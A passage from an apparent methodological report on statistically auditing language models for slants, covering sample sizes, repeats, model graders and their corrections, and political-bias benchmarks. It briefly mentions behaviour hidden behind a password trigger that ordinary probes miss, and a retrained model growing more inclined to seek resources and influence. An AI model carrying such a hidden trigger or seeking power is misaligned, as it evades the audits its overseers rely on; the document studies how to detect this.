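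design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With ten repeats per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. An audit with 10,000 answers to 1,000 prompts is then about as informative as one with 1,800 answers to 1,800 different prompts. Ten repeats of a prompt are worth about 1.8 independent answers, and no number of repeats would be worth more than two.

Correlations this high do occur. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge the same items ten times each, and the correlation between repeated judgments ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten judgments therefore carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Treating them as ten independent judgments would typically have made the standard error almost three times too small.

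A paired audit usually does better, because the correlation that matters is that of the difference between the two versions. The only variation left between prompts is in the slant itself, which may be strong for some purchases and absent or reversed for others. If the slant has a standard deviation of ω across prompts, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference when the auditor repeats a single pair, then the average over N prompts, each asked m times, has a variance of

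ω²/N + σ²/(N × m).

More repeats shrink only the second term. Suppose that the slant averages two points but varies between prompts with a standard deviation of ten points, and that 10% of pairs are discordant. The correlation is then only 0.1. Detecting the slant with 80% power would take the following numbers:

| Times the auditor sends each pair | Different paired prompts needed | Pairs sent in total |
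|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,962 | 1,962 |
| 2 | 1,079 | 2,158 |
| 10 | 373 | 3,730 |
| 100 | 214 | 21,400 |
| No limit | about 196 | no limit |

An auditor with only 20 prompts could not reliably detect this slant, however many times they sent each prompt. The smallest average slant they could detect would be about 6.3 points, because 20 prompts might by chance include too many that favour one side.

Prompts built from the same template are related too, even if the products and names in them differ. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect with school mathematics problems generated by changing the details in a set of templates. Across random selections of 100 problems, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. An analysis that ignored the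 templates produced confidence intervals of about the same width in both cases, so with ten templates its 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

The correlation can also be very low. In the same study, it was only about 0.04 between programming tasks from the same software project, across 12 projects, compared with 0.74 for the mathematics templates. An auditor therefore has to run a small pilot to estimate it. Qiu's pilots used 15 of the 100 original mathematics questions. Over 20 ways of choosing those questions, the median predicted factor by which using ten templates would multiply the standard deviation was 3.49, and the median measured factor on the remaining questions was 3.52. Individual pilots were wrong by up to 16%. The simple design-effect formula gave a factor of only 2.77 because it ignores that the problems came from a small pool. An auditor who draws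 a large share of a limited set of prompts needs to correct for this.

The pilot should also measure the same thing as the audit. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 answers to each. Differences between prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, and repeated answers to the same prompt accounted for 11%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 4% and 34%, so a pilot that counted ideas would have been a poor guide to an audit of their originality. Some of the ten prompts were deliberately different, such as one that assigned the model a creative persona, so ordinary rewording would probably matter less.

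Researchers seem to disagree about whether it is worth asking a model the same question more than once. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested ways of dividing a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Asking each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using every available question before varying the wording of the instructions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends averaging repeated answers. On a coding test with 164 questions, two models' scores had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each question reduced it to between 2 and 4.

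The two results are consistent. Messing estimated average scores, and most of the variance came from differences in difficulty between questions, which repeats can't reduce. Wang's pairing had already removed most of the effect of difficulty, so most of the remaining variance came from chance variation in the answers. A paired audit for slants is closer to Wang's case, so repeats may help it considerably. But a call that repeats an old prompt costs as much as a call with a new one and never gives more information about the average slant, so repeats are best kept for when the auditor has run out of good prompts. Even then, new wordings may be a better use of the money, because in Messing's test they continued to reduce the error after the questions had run out.

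Different wordings of a question don't count as separate questions, so Kaplan treats the six wordings of each question as one unit and calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole questions. The study also collected two sets of answers from every version of the models and compared them, since any difference between the two sets must be due to chance. For one group of questions, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, about as often as expected. An auditor can easily run the same check, but it can't measure variation between prompts, because both sets of answers come from the same prompts.

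### A result on fixed questions and a result that generalises

Whether variation between prompts matters depends on the claim the auditor wants to make. With 20 prompts and enough repeats, an auditor can measure very precisely how much the model favours A on those prompts. That may be enough to show that the model can favour A. But a claim about how the model treats A in purchasing questions in general has to allow for the fact that another 20 prompts might have given a different result.

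*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this distinction. The report, published in February 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-3, calls a model's performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and its performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". The confidence interval for generalized accuracy is wider. NIST's summary, *New Report*, points out that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The same could be true of suppliers A and B.

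Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression that estimates both kinds of variation at once. For the supplier audit, it could take the form

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × s + uᵢ + vᵢ × s,

where s is 1 when the prompt concerns supplier A and 0 when it concerns B. The number b is the average slant, in log-odds. The term uᵢ describes how generous prompt i makes the model to both suppliers, and vᵢ describes how far the slant on that prompt departs from the average. Instead of estimating every uᵢ and vᵢ separately, the method assumes that they follow a bell curve and estimates its width. If the assumption is roughly right, the resulting intervals for generalized accuracy are narrower than those from simple averages. Keller and colleagues confirmed this with simulated data and with the results of 22 models on three benchmarks.

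The estimated widths also help show whether to use the next call to repeat a question or ask a new one. In NIST's summary, the models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. On word problems about simple tables, they answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On problems about logical fallacies, the questions were more alike in difficulty, but the answers to each one varied more. Repeating questions would therefore improve the precision of the average score more on the second task than on the first.

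Mixed models can help when an auditor has only a few answers on each topic. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, uses a version that remains stable with fewer than 20 results per test. It relies on partial pooling, which moves the estimate for each small group towards the average of the others. This reduces the influence of a few unusual answers, but it can also understate a narrow slant. If a language model favours one country only on questions about sanctions, partial pooling will make the sanctions result look more like the rest. To measure such a slant, the auditor should collect enough answers on that topic to analyse it separately.

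### What output probabilities add

Some providers show the probability the model gave each possible next token. If a prompt requires the answer to begin with "yes" or "no", the auditor can read off the probability of "yes" instead of estimating it from repeated answers. Suppose that in one scenario the model has a 52% probability of shortlisting candidate A and a 50% probability of shortlisting candidate B. Two calls are enough to see the gap, whereas an auditor who could only count answers would need almost 10,000 for each candidate to detect it reliably.

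Using exact probabilities is equivalent to repeating each prompt an unlimited number of times. In the example with a two-point slant that varies by ten points, it would reduce the number of paired prompts needed from 1,962 to about 196, each sent once. It wouldn't reduce the number further, because the slant still varies from prompt to prompt. In a similar case with 198 questions, Miller calculates that collecting ten answers to each question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. With exact probabilities, the same formula gives about 6.6.

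In simulations where Yang and colleagues controlled the true effect, measures based on probabilities reliably detected moderate effects, while the flip rate barely outperformed chance. The difference was greatest for a question that the model answered "yes" 99 times out of 100.

The method can't be used with the many commercial services that don't provide the probabilities, and it is of little use for free text. When a model reasons before answering, the probabilities also miss some of the variation, because a different chain of reasoning could lead to a different probability.

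Setting the temperature to zero is no substitute for repeating prompts, because it in effect rounds each prompt's probability to 0% or 100%. In Miller's example, the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and setting the temperature to zero triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. This removes noise that the auditor could have averaged out with repeats, but adds noise that only new questions can reduce.

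### Behaviour that almost never occurs

Some behaviour should never happen in an even-handed model. For example, a slanted model might occasionally recommend a particular company in answer to an unrelated question. To detect such behaviour, the auditor can look for a single case instead of comparing two rates.

If the behaviour occurs in a proportion p of answers, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent probes is (1 − p)ⁿ. When an audit finds no cases, the 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. That limit is p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An auditor who sees no cases in 1,000 probes can conclude at the 95% level that the rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows up to about 3,000 cases in a million similar conversations. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 probes with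 no cases.

Rare behaviour of this kind is much easier to detect than a small slant. With about 3,000 probes, an auditor can rule out a rate above 0.1%, while detecting a gap of 0.1 points between two evenly matched suppliers takes 7.8 million unpaired probes. This is because a single unexplained recommendation is easy to notice when the normal rate is zero, whereas one extra recommendation of A is hard to distinguish from the hundreds that A would receive anyway.

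The rule requires independent probes that resemble the conversations the auditor cares about. Sending ten prompts 100 times each gives a limit for those ten prompts but very little information about any others. If the behaviour appears only after a password, ordinary probes will almost certainly miss it, however many are sent.

### Showing that there is no slant

A developer may want to claim that its model has no slant, or a regulator may want to confirm it. An audit cannot show that a gap is exactly zero, but it can show that the gap is smaller than some margin. This takes an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the gap is at least as large as the margin, whereas a standard test starts by assuming that there is no gap. The auditor then has to collect enough evidence to reject the assumption of a large gap.

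With a margin of one point, the auditor runs two tests, each at the 5% level. One asks whether the gap is below +1 point, and the other whether it is above −1 point. Passing both is the same as having a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely between −1 and +1. Each test requires 1.64 standard errors for significance. For both to succeed 80% of the time when the true gap is zero, each can fail only 10% of the time, which takes another 1.28. The number of probes is therefore

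n = (1.64 + 1.28)² × 0.5 / δ² ≈ 4.28 / δ² per arm,

or about 42,800 per arm for a margin of one point. A paired audit with 10% discordant pairs needs about 8,600 pairs. These are the most favourable figures, since they assume a perfectly even-handed model. If the true gap is half a point, the claim that it is under one point is still correct, but proving it takes about 124,000 unpaired probes per arm.

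Reports of "no significant difference" often rest on far fewer probes. Kaplan tested refusals of harmful requests with 35 questions, and calculates that the smallest change this set could reliably detect was between 11 and 23 points. Kaplan therefore reports each null result with an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. Readers can then decide whether the range is narrow enough. Kaplan did not fix the reference value of five points before taking the measurements, so it is weaker evidence than a margin announced in advance.

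Even a narrow bound applies only to the settings and topics in the audit. Kaplan retrained a small model on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful, and tested whether it had become more inclined to seek resources and influence for itself. With the model's step-by-step reasoning on, the change was 1.2 points, with a 95% interval that included zero and extended to about 3 points in the harmful direction. With the reasoning off, the change was 30 points. More probes with the reasoning on would have narrowed the interval but still misled anyone using the model with the reasoning off.

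A slant confined to one topic can likewise go undetected in a general audit. Suppose a model favours one country by 20 points, but only on a topic that makes up 1% of the prompts. The gap across all prompts is then 0.2 points, which takes about 980,000 unpaired probes per arm to detect. An auditor who tests only that topic needs about 98 per arm, although one who searches many topics needs a stricter threshold for each.

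Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, derive a similar rule for a different technique, training a simple classifier to find signs of bias in a model's internal activity. The sample size needed scales with the inverse square of the share of texts that contain any relevant information. They argue that below a certain threshold, a null result should be described as "underpowered", not "unbiased". The same description would suit null results from many prompt-based audits.

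### What the probes cost

The price of a probe depends on the model and the length of the answer. *The Dice Roll Method* uses an average of half a cent per call for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a model from Perplexity, with answers of up to 1,024 tokens. Newer models have since replaced some of these, so the following costs are only a rough guide. They assume every prompt is different.

| Aim of the audit | Calls | Cost at half a cent per call |
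|---|---|---|
| Detect a 5-point gap, unpaired | 3,140 | $16 |
| Detect a 2-point gap, unpaired | 19,622 | $98 |
| Detect a 2-point gap, paired, 10% discordant | 3,924 | $20 |
| Detect a 1-point gap, unpaired | 78,488 | $392 |
| Show that a gap is under 1 point, unpaired | 85,600 | $428 |
| Detect a 0.1-point gap, paired, 10% discordant | 1.6 million | $7,800 |
| Detect a 0.1-point gap, unpaired | 7.8 million | $39,000 |

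A model that reasons at length might cost ten cents per call, so the 3,924 probes in the paired audit for a two-point gap would cost about $390. Having a second model grade each answer adds another call, and grading errors can raise the number of probes needed. Audits of agents, which carry out long tasks instead of answering questions, can cost much more. Luettgau and colleagues note that a single task can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. At $200 per task, the same number of probes would cost about $785,000.

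Cost is therefore not a good reason to use a small sample for ordinary questions. *The Dice Roll Method* says that limits on how fast a provider accepts requests are usually a greater obstacle than fees. Even so, several of the brand audits it reanalyses collected only five answers per question. In its simulations of a single question asked in two versions, five answers per version gave at most a 23% chance of detecting a large difference in the number of brands named. Reaching an 80% chance took 15 to 25.

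These results need some caution because the paper's author is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, whose commercial product uses the protocol, and all five reanalysed studies came from the author's own research group. The first version of the paper also contained serious errors. Some of its results came from artificial data that had replaced the real data, and others came from a field that counted how often the word "research" appeared. The corrected version withdraws the fixed numbers of repeats recommended in the first and recommends running a pilot instead, which agrees with independent work by Qiu and Messing. The simulations also match what the standard formulas predict, so the warning about five repeats doesn't depend on trusting the original data.

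The prompts will probably cost more than the answers. An auditor can buy 2,000 pairs of answers for about $20, but also needs 2,000 realistic purchasing scenarios that differ in more than a product name. A language model can draft them cheaply, though its drafts may resemble one another as problems from one template do. In a narrow domain, such as a particular sanctions regime, there may not be 2,000 distinct questions to ask.

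## How far can the grader be trusted?

When the audited model answers in free text, a grader has to classify each answer, for example by whether it recommends a supplier. Most large audits use a second language model for this, and it makes mistakes. Mistakes that are equally common on both sides of the comparison make a slant look smaller than it is, but if they are more common on one side, they can make an even-handed model look slanted or hide a real slant. Sending more probes does not correct this.

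### Why a model does the grading

People read too slowly to grade a large audit. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that ran 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political perspectives on six models, producing 16,200 answers. At two minutes per answer, one person would need 540 hours to read them. Anthropic had used human raters in an earlier version of the test, and replaced them with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to cover hundreds of political stances.

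Model graders are fairly accurate. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared labels from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with human labels on about 7,800 texts, some of which contained hate speech. The labels matched for 86.4% of the texts. In most of the mismatches, the model marked a text as hateful that people had judged harmless. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this imbalance, so an auditor needs a separate figure for each kind of mistake.

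### Errors that are equal on both sides

Suppose the audited model writes a paragraph about each supplier, and the grader decides whether the paragraph recommends it. The grader's sensitivity (Se) is the share of real recommendations that it marks as recommendations. Its specificity (Sp) is the share of all other answers that it correctly marks as not recommending the supplier. "Real" here means what a careful human reader would decide. If the model really recommends a supplier in a share p of its answers, the grader will report

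observed share = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p) = (Se + Sp − 1) × p + (1 − Sp).

If Se and Sp are the same for both suppliers, the last term cancels when the auditor subtracts one share from the other:

observed gap = (Se + Sp − 1) × true gap.

A grader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity shrinks the measured gap to 0.8 of its true size, so a two-point slant looks like 1.6 points. The number of probes needed therefore rises by a factor of 1/0.8², or about 1.56. An unpaired audit for a two-point slant needs about 15,300 probes per arm, instead of 9,811 with a perfect grader. If sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, the audit needs 2.8 times as many probes as with a perfect grader.

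Random grader errors weaken paired audits more than unpaired ones, because the grader will sometimes give different verdicts on two answers that deserve the same one. If 10% of pairs are truly discordant and the 90%-accurate grader's errors on the two answers are independent, it will mark about 24% as discordant. Detecting a two-point gap then takes roughly 7,500 pairs instead of 1,962, which is still half as many probes as the unpaired audit needs with the same grader.

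An auditor can lower a grader's specificity by accident. Many grading prompts contain a few examples with the correct verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" verdicts in these examples. When most were "yes", the grader accepted more answers, which raised the measured accuracy on one question-answering test by 26.8 points. An equal skew towards "no" had no such effect. Balancing the examples removes the inflation. If both sides get the same prompt, the inflation need not create a slant, but it can make a real one look smaller.

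Specificity matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model inserts an unrequested recommendation of one company into 0.1% of its answers, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The grader will flag about 1.1% of the answers, and eleven of every twelve flags will be false. An auditor looking for individual cases therefore has to read the flagged answers. False flags are also a problem for OpenAI's estimate of political bias in real ChatGPT traffic.

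### Errors that differ between the sides

The grader's net error for one supplier is its false positives minus its false negatives, as a share of all answers:

b = (1 − Sp) × (1 − p) − (1 − Se) × p.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows that the observed gap differs from the true gap by exactly the difference between the two sides' values of b. Epidemiologists have known since the 1950s that a medical test that works better in one group than in another distorts comparisons between them in the same way.

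In the following example, the model has no slant, but the grader is two percentage points less likely to mark an answer as a recommendation when the answer is about supplier B, whether or not it is one.

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that really recommend the supplier | 50% | 50% |
| Grader's sensitivity | 90% | 88% |
| Grader's specificity | 90% | 92% |
| Answers the grader marks as recommendations | 50% | 48% |

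The audit reports a two-point slant towards A that does not exist. With 10,000 answers per supplier, the p-value is about 0.005, and with 100,000 the false result looks certain. The same grader could also hide a slant. If the model recommended B in 52.5% of answers and A in 50%, the grader would report 50% for both.

The grader is exactly 90% accurate for each supplier, so even checking each supplier's accuracy would not reveal the problem. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a study of language models as annotators in social science, therefore recommends measuring errors separately for each correct label instead of relying on average accuracy.

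Crayton found a distortion of this kind in real data. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, then received follow-up prompts that pressed them to varying degrees. An automatic scorer, which passed difficult cases to a language model, marked whether each response made an unsupported claim. In a check of 288 responses, it agreed with a reference rater 92% of the time. Its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt, though chance could explain that range with so few responses. On 300 matched cases, the rate of unsupported claims was 9.3 points higher after a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral one, according to the scorer. According to the reference rater, the difference was only 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The choice of grader therefore changed the result, but the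 study can't establish which grader was right because the reference rater was also a language model.

A grader can make more errors on one side than the other even if it doesn't react to the side itself. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) makes this point about successive versions of an AI agent. If the new version solves tasks whose solutions are harder to recognise, the grader will miss more of its successes. Similarly, if a model recommends A in plain words and B with many qualifications, a grader may miss more of the recommendations of B.

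### Biases in model graders

*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), an early experiment, tested whether graders react to party names. Four models, all now outdated, labelled the stance on immigration in 200 statements from Austrian election manifestos as positive, neutral or negative. Each statement appeared without a party name and with each of four party names. Adding the Green Party's name made a "positive" label 13.9 points more likely, and adding the far-right Freedom Party's name made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. Human coders in the original experiment had also reacted to those two names, but not to the name of the centre-left Social Democrats, which did affect the models.

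An author's stated nationality has a similar effect. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, collected 192,000 assessments of 4,800 statements from four models. The models agreed closely with one another when the prompt gave no source. When it attributed a statement to a Chinese author, all four models gave lower scores, particularly DeepSeek Reasoner, which is itself Chinese. An audit of slants towards countries could therefore measure the grader's reaction to a country's name instead of the slant in the audited model's answers.

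A grader's scores can also be shifted in one direction, so that balanced text appears slanted. Khetan and Khetan (2026) chose three graders with different leanings for *PoliticsBench*, their test of political values, and checked them on three control texts. On a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left), the graders gave the left-leaning text an average of 50.1 and the right-leaning one −62.3. The balanced text averaged 15.5, with little difference between the graders. Seven of the eight models in the study averaged between about 25 and 39, so a sizeable part of their apparent lean could come from the graders. However, one control text is weak evidence for the size of the shift, and whether that text was balanced is a matter of judgement.

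Researchers also worry that graders favour their own writing. A grader may score its own answers highly because they are good, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a model's scores with those of other graders. It finds that both the style of the answers and the grader's post-training data influence self-preference.

In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four models rate articles on 1,394 politicians for bias, both in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, which xAI's model Grok writes. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%, and all four models gave the same rating just 24% of the time. All four found more bias in Grokipedia, but on a scale from 0 to 2 the gap was 0.24 for Claude and 0.04 for Grok, the smallest of the four. Grok's small gap could be self-preference, or Grok may distinguish less between articles of any kind. Vlahos and colleagues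 had no human ratings that could settle the question.

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) is more reassuring. It tested three models on four datasets and found that they did not consistently agree more with annotators from particular demographic groups. The best predictor of a mismatch between a model and the annotators was how much the annotators disagreed among themselves. The study did not test for reactions to party names or nationalities. Its results suggest that errors concentrate in ambiguous texts, and a small slant may well consist of slight differences between ambiguous answers.

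### Anthropic's cross-check

In Anthropic's test, the grader sees both answers in a pair and judges whether the first is better, the second is better, or both are similarly helpful. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, which documents the test, counts a pair as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 50%. The score therefore doesn't show which side got the worse answer.

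Because Claude was grading itself and its competitors, Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade the answers to 250 prompts from each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human raters in a similar evaluation agreed on only 85%. These figures overstate the graders' reliability, because most pairs were even-handed and graders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.55 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which implies that they would have agreed on about 82% of pairs if each had assigned its verdicts at random in the same proportions.

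The graders differed most on Meta's Llama 4, which had the lowest score in the main test, at 66%. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that a manual check found GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but avoided the request, for instance by saying that the issue is complex. GPT-5 also accepted some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly better argued. Claude marked such pairs as uneven.

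The disagreement is about what even-handedness means, so more pairs would not resolve it. It was also greatest for the model with the most apparent slant, where the grader's accuracy matters most. Llama 4's last place is fairly secure, since the next-lowest model scored 89%. The four best models scored between 94% and 97%, which is too close for a cross-check with this much disagreement to establish their order.

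### Keeping the side out of the grade

The simplest remedy is blinding. The auditor replaces the names of both suppliers in the model's answer with "the supplier" before sending it to the grader, so the grader cannot react to a name. Blinding rarely works for political content, because every paragraph of an essay in favour of gun control shows which side it takes.

If blinding is impossible, the auditor can measure how much the names affect the grader's verdicts. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tests hate-speech classifiers on sentences that are identical except for which of seven groups they mention. The supplier auditor can similarly swap the names in finished answers and grade them again. If the swap changes 5% of the verdicts, about 980 answers are enough to detect a two-point preference for one name. The test needs no human labels, but it cannot detect errors caused by how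 the answers are written.

When the grader compares two answers, their order matters too. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most model graders favoured the first answer. Only GPT-4 gave the same verdict in more than 60% of cases when the answers were swapped. If an auditor always put A's answer first, this bias would skew the results towards A. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends grading each pair in both orders and, if the verdict flips, recording a tie or sending the pair to a person.

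Using several graders shows how much the result depends on the choice of grader. Averaging their scores reduces errors that they don't share, but not shared errors such as the 15.5 points that all three graders in *PoliticsBench* gave to a balanced text.

### Correcting the result with human labels

To correct errors that remain, people have to label some of the answers. The Rogan-Gladen method, which comes from medical screening, uses these labels to estimate sensitivity and specificity, then reverses the earlier formula:

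corrected share = (observed share + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

For supplier B in the example, this gives (0.48 + 0.92 − 1) / 0.80 = 50%, and the false slant disappears. The auditor has to estimate Se and Sp separately for each side, because using the same estimates for both would leave the false slant in place.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is more direct. It takes the grader's share for all answers and subtracts the grader's average error in the labelled sample. If the grader's share for B is two points too low in that sample, PPI adds two points. A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader less weight when its grades are less informative.

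*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method and proves that PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. Its formulas give the following numbers of human labels needed per side to detect a two-point gap with 80% power in an unpaired audit, if the true shares are near 50% and the grader has scored an unlimited number of other answers.

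| Grader's sensitivity and specificity | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% each | 17,400 | 7,800 | 6,300 |
| 90% each | 5,500 | 3,900 | 3,500 |
| 95% each | 2,300 | 2,000 | 1,900 |

Without a grader, people would have to label 9,811 answers per side, so using Rogan-Gladen with an 80% grader is worse than using no grader. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the break-even point, which is about 85% for both sensitivity and specificity when the true share is 50%. None of the seven graders tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

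Lee and colleagues show that Rogan-Gladen, unlike PPI, stays unbiased when the labelled sample has a different mix of "yes" and "no" from the audit, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. An auditor who labels a random sample of the audit's own answers can use PPI. Rogan-Gladen suits an auditor who wants to reuse old labels for a new model, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this assumes the grader judges both models equally well. In the hate-speech study, the grader's errors varied with the model that had written the text, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

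In a paired audit, a grader saves less human work. If 10% of pairs are discordant and the reader is perfect, detecting a two-point slant takes 1,962 pairs, or about 3,900 labels. Adding a 90% accurate grader through PPI++ reduces this to roughly 1,450 pairs, or 2,900 labels, if the grader's errors on the two answers are independent. Ordinary PPI would require twice as many labels as using no grader. At two minutes per label, even 2,900 labels take almost 100 hours, while the probes for the same audit cost about $20.

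Actual checks are often far smaller. Crayton had 48 labelled responses per prompt, and the Rogan-Gladen correction for one comparison gave an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points. In an audit by the security company CrowdStrike, people scored 85 answers. With that many labels divided evenly between two sides, an auditor using a grader that is 90% accurate could reliably detect a difference in the grader's net error only if it were about 19 points or more.

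All these corrections assume the human labels are correct, but Anthropic's human raters disagreed on 15% of pairs and the Austrian coders reacted to party names. The labelers therefore need blinding as much as the grader does, and a second person should label at least some of the same answers so the auditor can measure how often the two disagree.

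## What do political-bias benchmarks measure?

A political-bias benchmark is a fixed set of political prompts with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Every rule contains a definition of neutrality, and the score measures how far the model departs from it. In a questionnaire, neutral usually means the middle of the scale. Other benchmarks define it as equal help to both sides, the absence of opinions, or answers that readers consider fair. A model can therefore be neutral by one definition but not by another. Some of the best-known scores also don't show which side a model favours.

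### Questionnaires

The simplest design gives the model a test written for people. The Political Compass, a website public since 2001, presents 62 propositions with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It converts the answers into two coordinates between −10 and +10, one running from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. The result therefore shows the direction of a slant, and several studies have placed chatbots in the left-libertarian quadrant. Such studies typically gave the test only a few times, with a single wording.

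Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages. They ran each version of each model with 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format, option order and other details. Most models still leaned left-libertarian on average, but changing only the language often shifted a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The instructions and answer format also had sizeable effects. Slovenian and Persian moved the results about as much as French and German did, so a shortage of training text is not an obvious explanation for the language effect.

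When a model scores differently in two languages, the translation may be the cause. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the official translations of the Political Compass and points out that a translated proposition may differ slightly in meaning from the original. If a model scores further left in French than in English, an auditor can't tell from the two scores alone whether the difference comes from the model or the questionnaire.

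The scoring formula creates further problems. The website does not publish it, so Debevc and colleagues submitted 372 sets of random answers and worked it out from the results. Eighteen propositions count towards the economic coordinate and 43 towards the social one. The remaining one, about restricting monopolies, has no effect. Random answers average out to the centre, but a single random attempt typically misses it by about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 4.4 points towards authoritarian, although its answers do not depend on the propositions. Language models also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gives this as a reason for collecting free-text answers as well as multiple-choice ones.

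Debevc and colleagues cancelled out models' preferences for a particular position or answer label by averaging over reversed orders of the options and their labels. With this correction, a model that guesses at random or always picks the first option ends up at the centre and looks moderate. The correction does not remove the tendency to agree, so a model that agrees with every proposition can still land far from the centre. The smallest model they tested, with one billion parameters, landed near the centre. Its answers pointed left and right equally often, as guesses would, and most were "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". About 70% of the largest Gemma model's answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction.

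A model's score can improve while its lean remains. When the researchers told that larger model to answer as a centrist, it mostly held the same positions more mildly. The share of "strongly" answers on economic propositions fell from 61% to 21%, but the share of answers pointing left fell only from 71% to 64%.

Models' answers to other questionnaires also depend on the prompt. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) replaced the Political Compass with policy choices that people in Chile, France and Brazil had faced in surveys. It varied the order of the two options and whether the prompt included the person's political position. The political pattern in the models' choices depended on the prompt.

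### Writing tasks at scale

People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, so Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* from 1.77 million prompts that users had sent to chatbots. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests, keeping the users' spelling, as in "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]". Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining every template with every version of each issue gives 2.49 million prompts.

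The experiments used 1,000 of the templates and collected five answers to each prompt from eight models current in November 2024. One of the eight, Llama 3.1 70B, also graded every answer on a five-step scale from entirely favourable to entirely unfavourable. It often confused "entirely" with "mostly" but almost never mistook support for opposition.

This is a large sample even for a single issue. With 5,000 answers to neutral prompts, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 1.4 points if all the answers are independent, and 3.1 points if repeated answers to the same prompt add no information.

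GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half of its answers on 180 of the 212 issues. It was neutral on 69 of these and leaned one way on the other 111. Some of this leaning is welcome, since 25 issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence, on which few people want a balanced essay. But the model also wrote consistently in favour of gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, issues on which Americans are divided.

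Supporting or opposing an issue doesn't by itself indicate a partisan leaning, so Röttger and colleagues compared the models' stances with those of US visitors to iSideWith, a website where people vote on political questions. They measured stance as support minus opposition, on a scale from −1 to +1. On 17 of the 20 issues that appeared in both sources, the models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican voters. The average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans.

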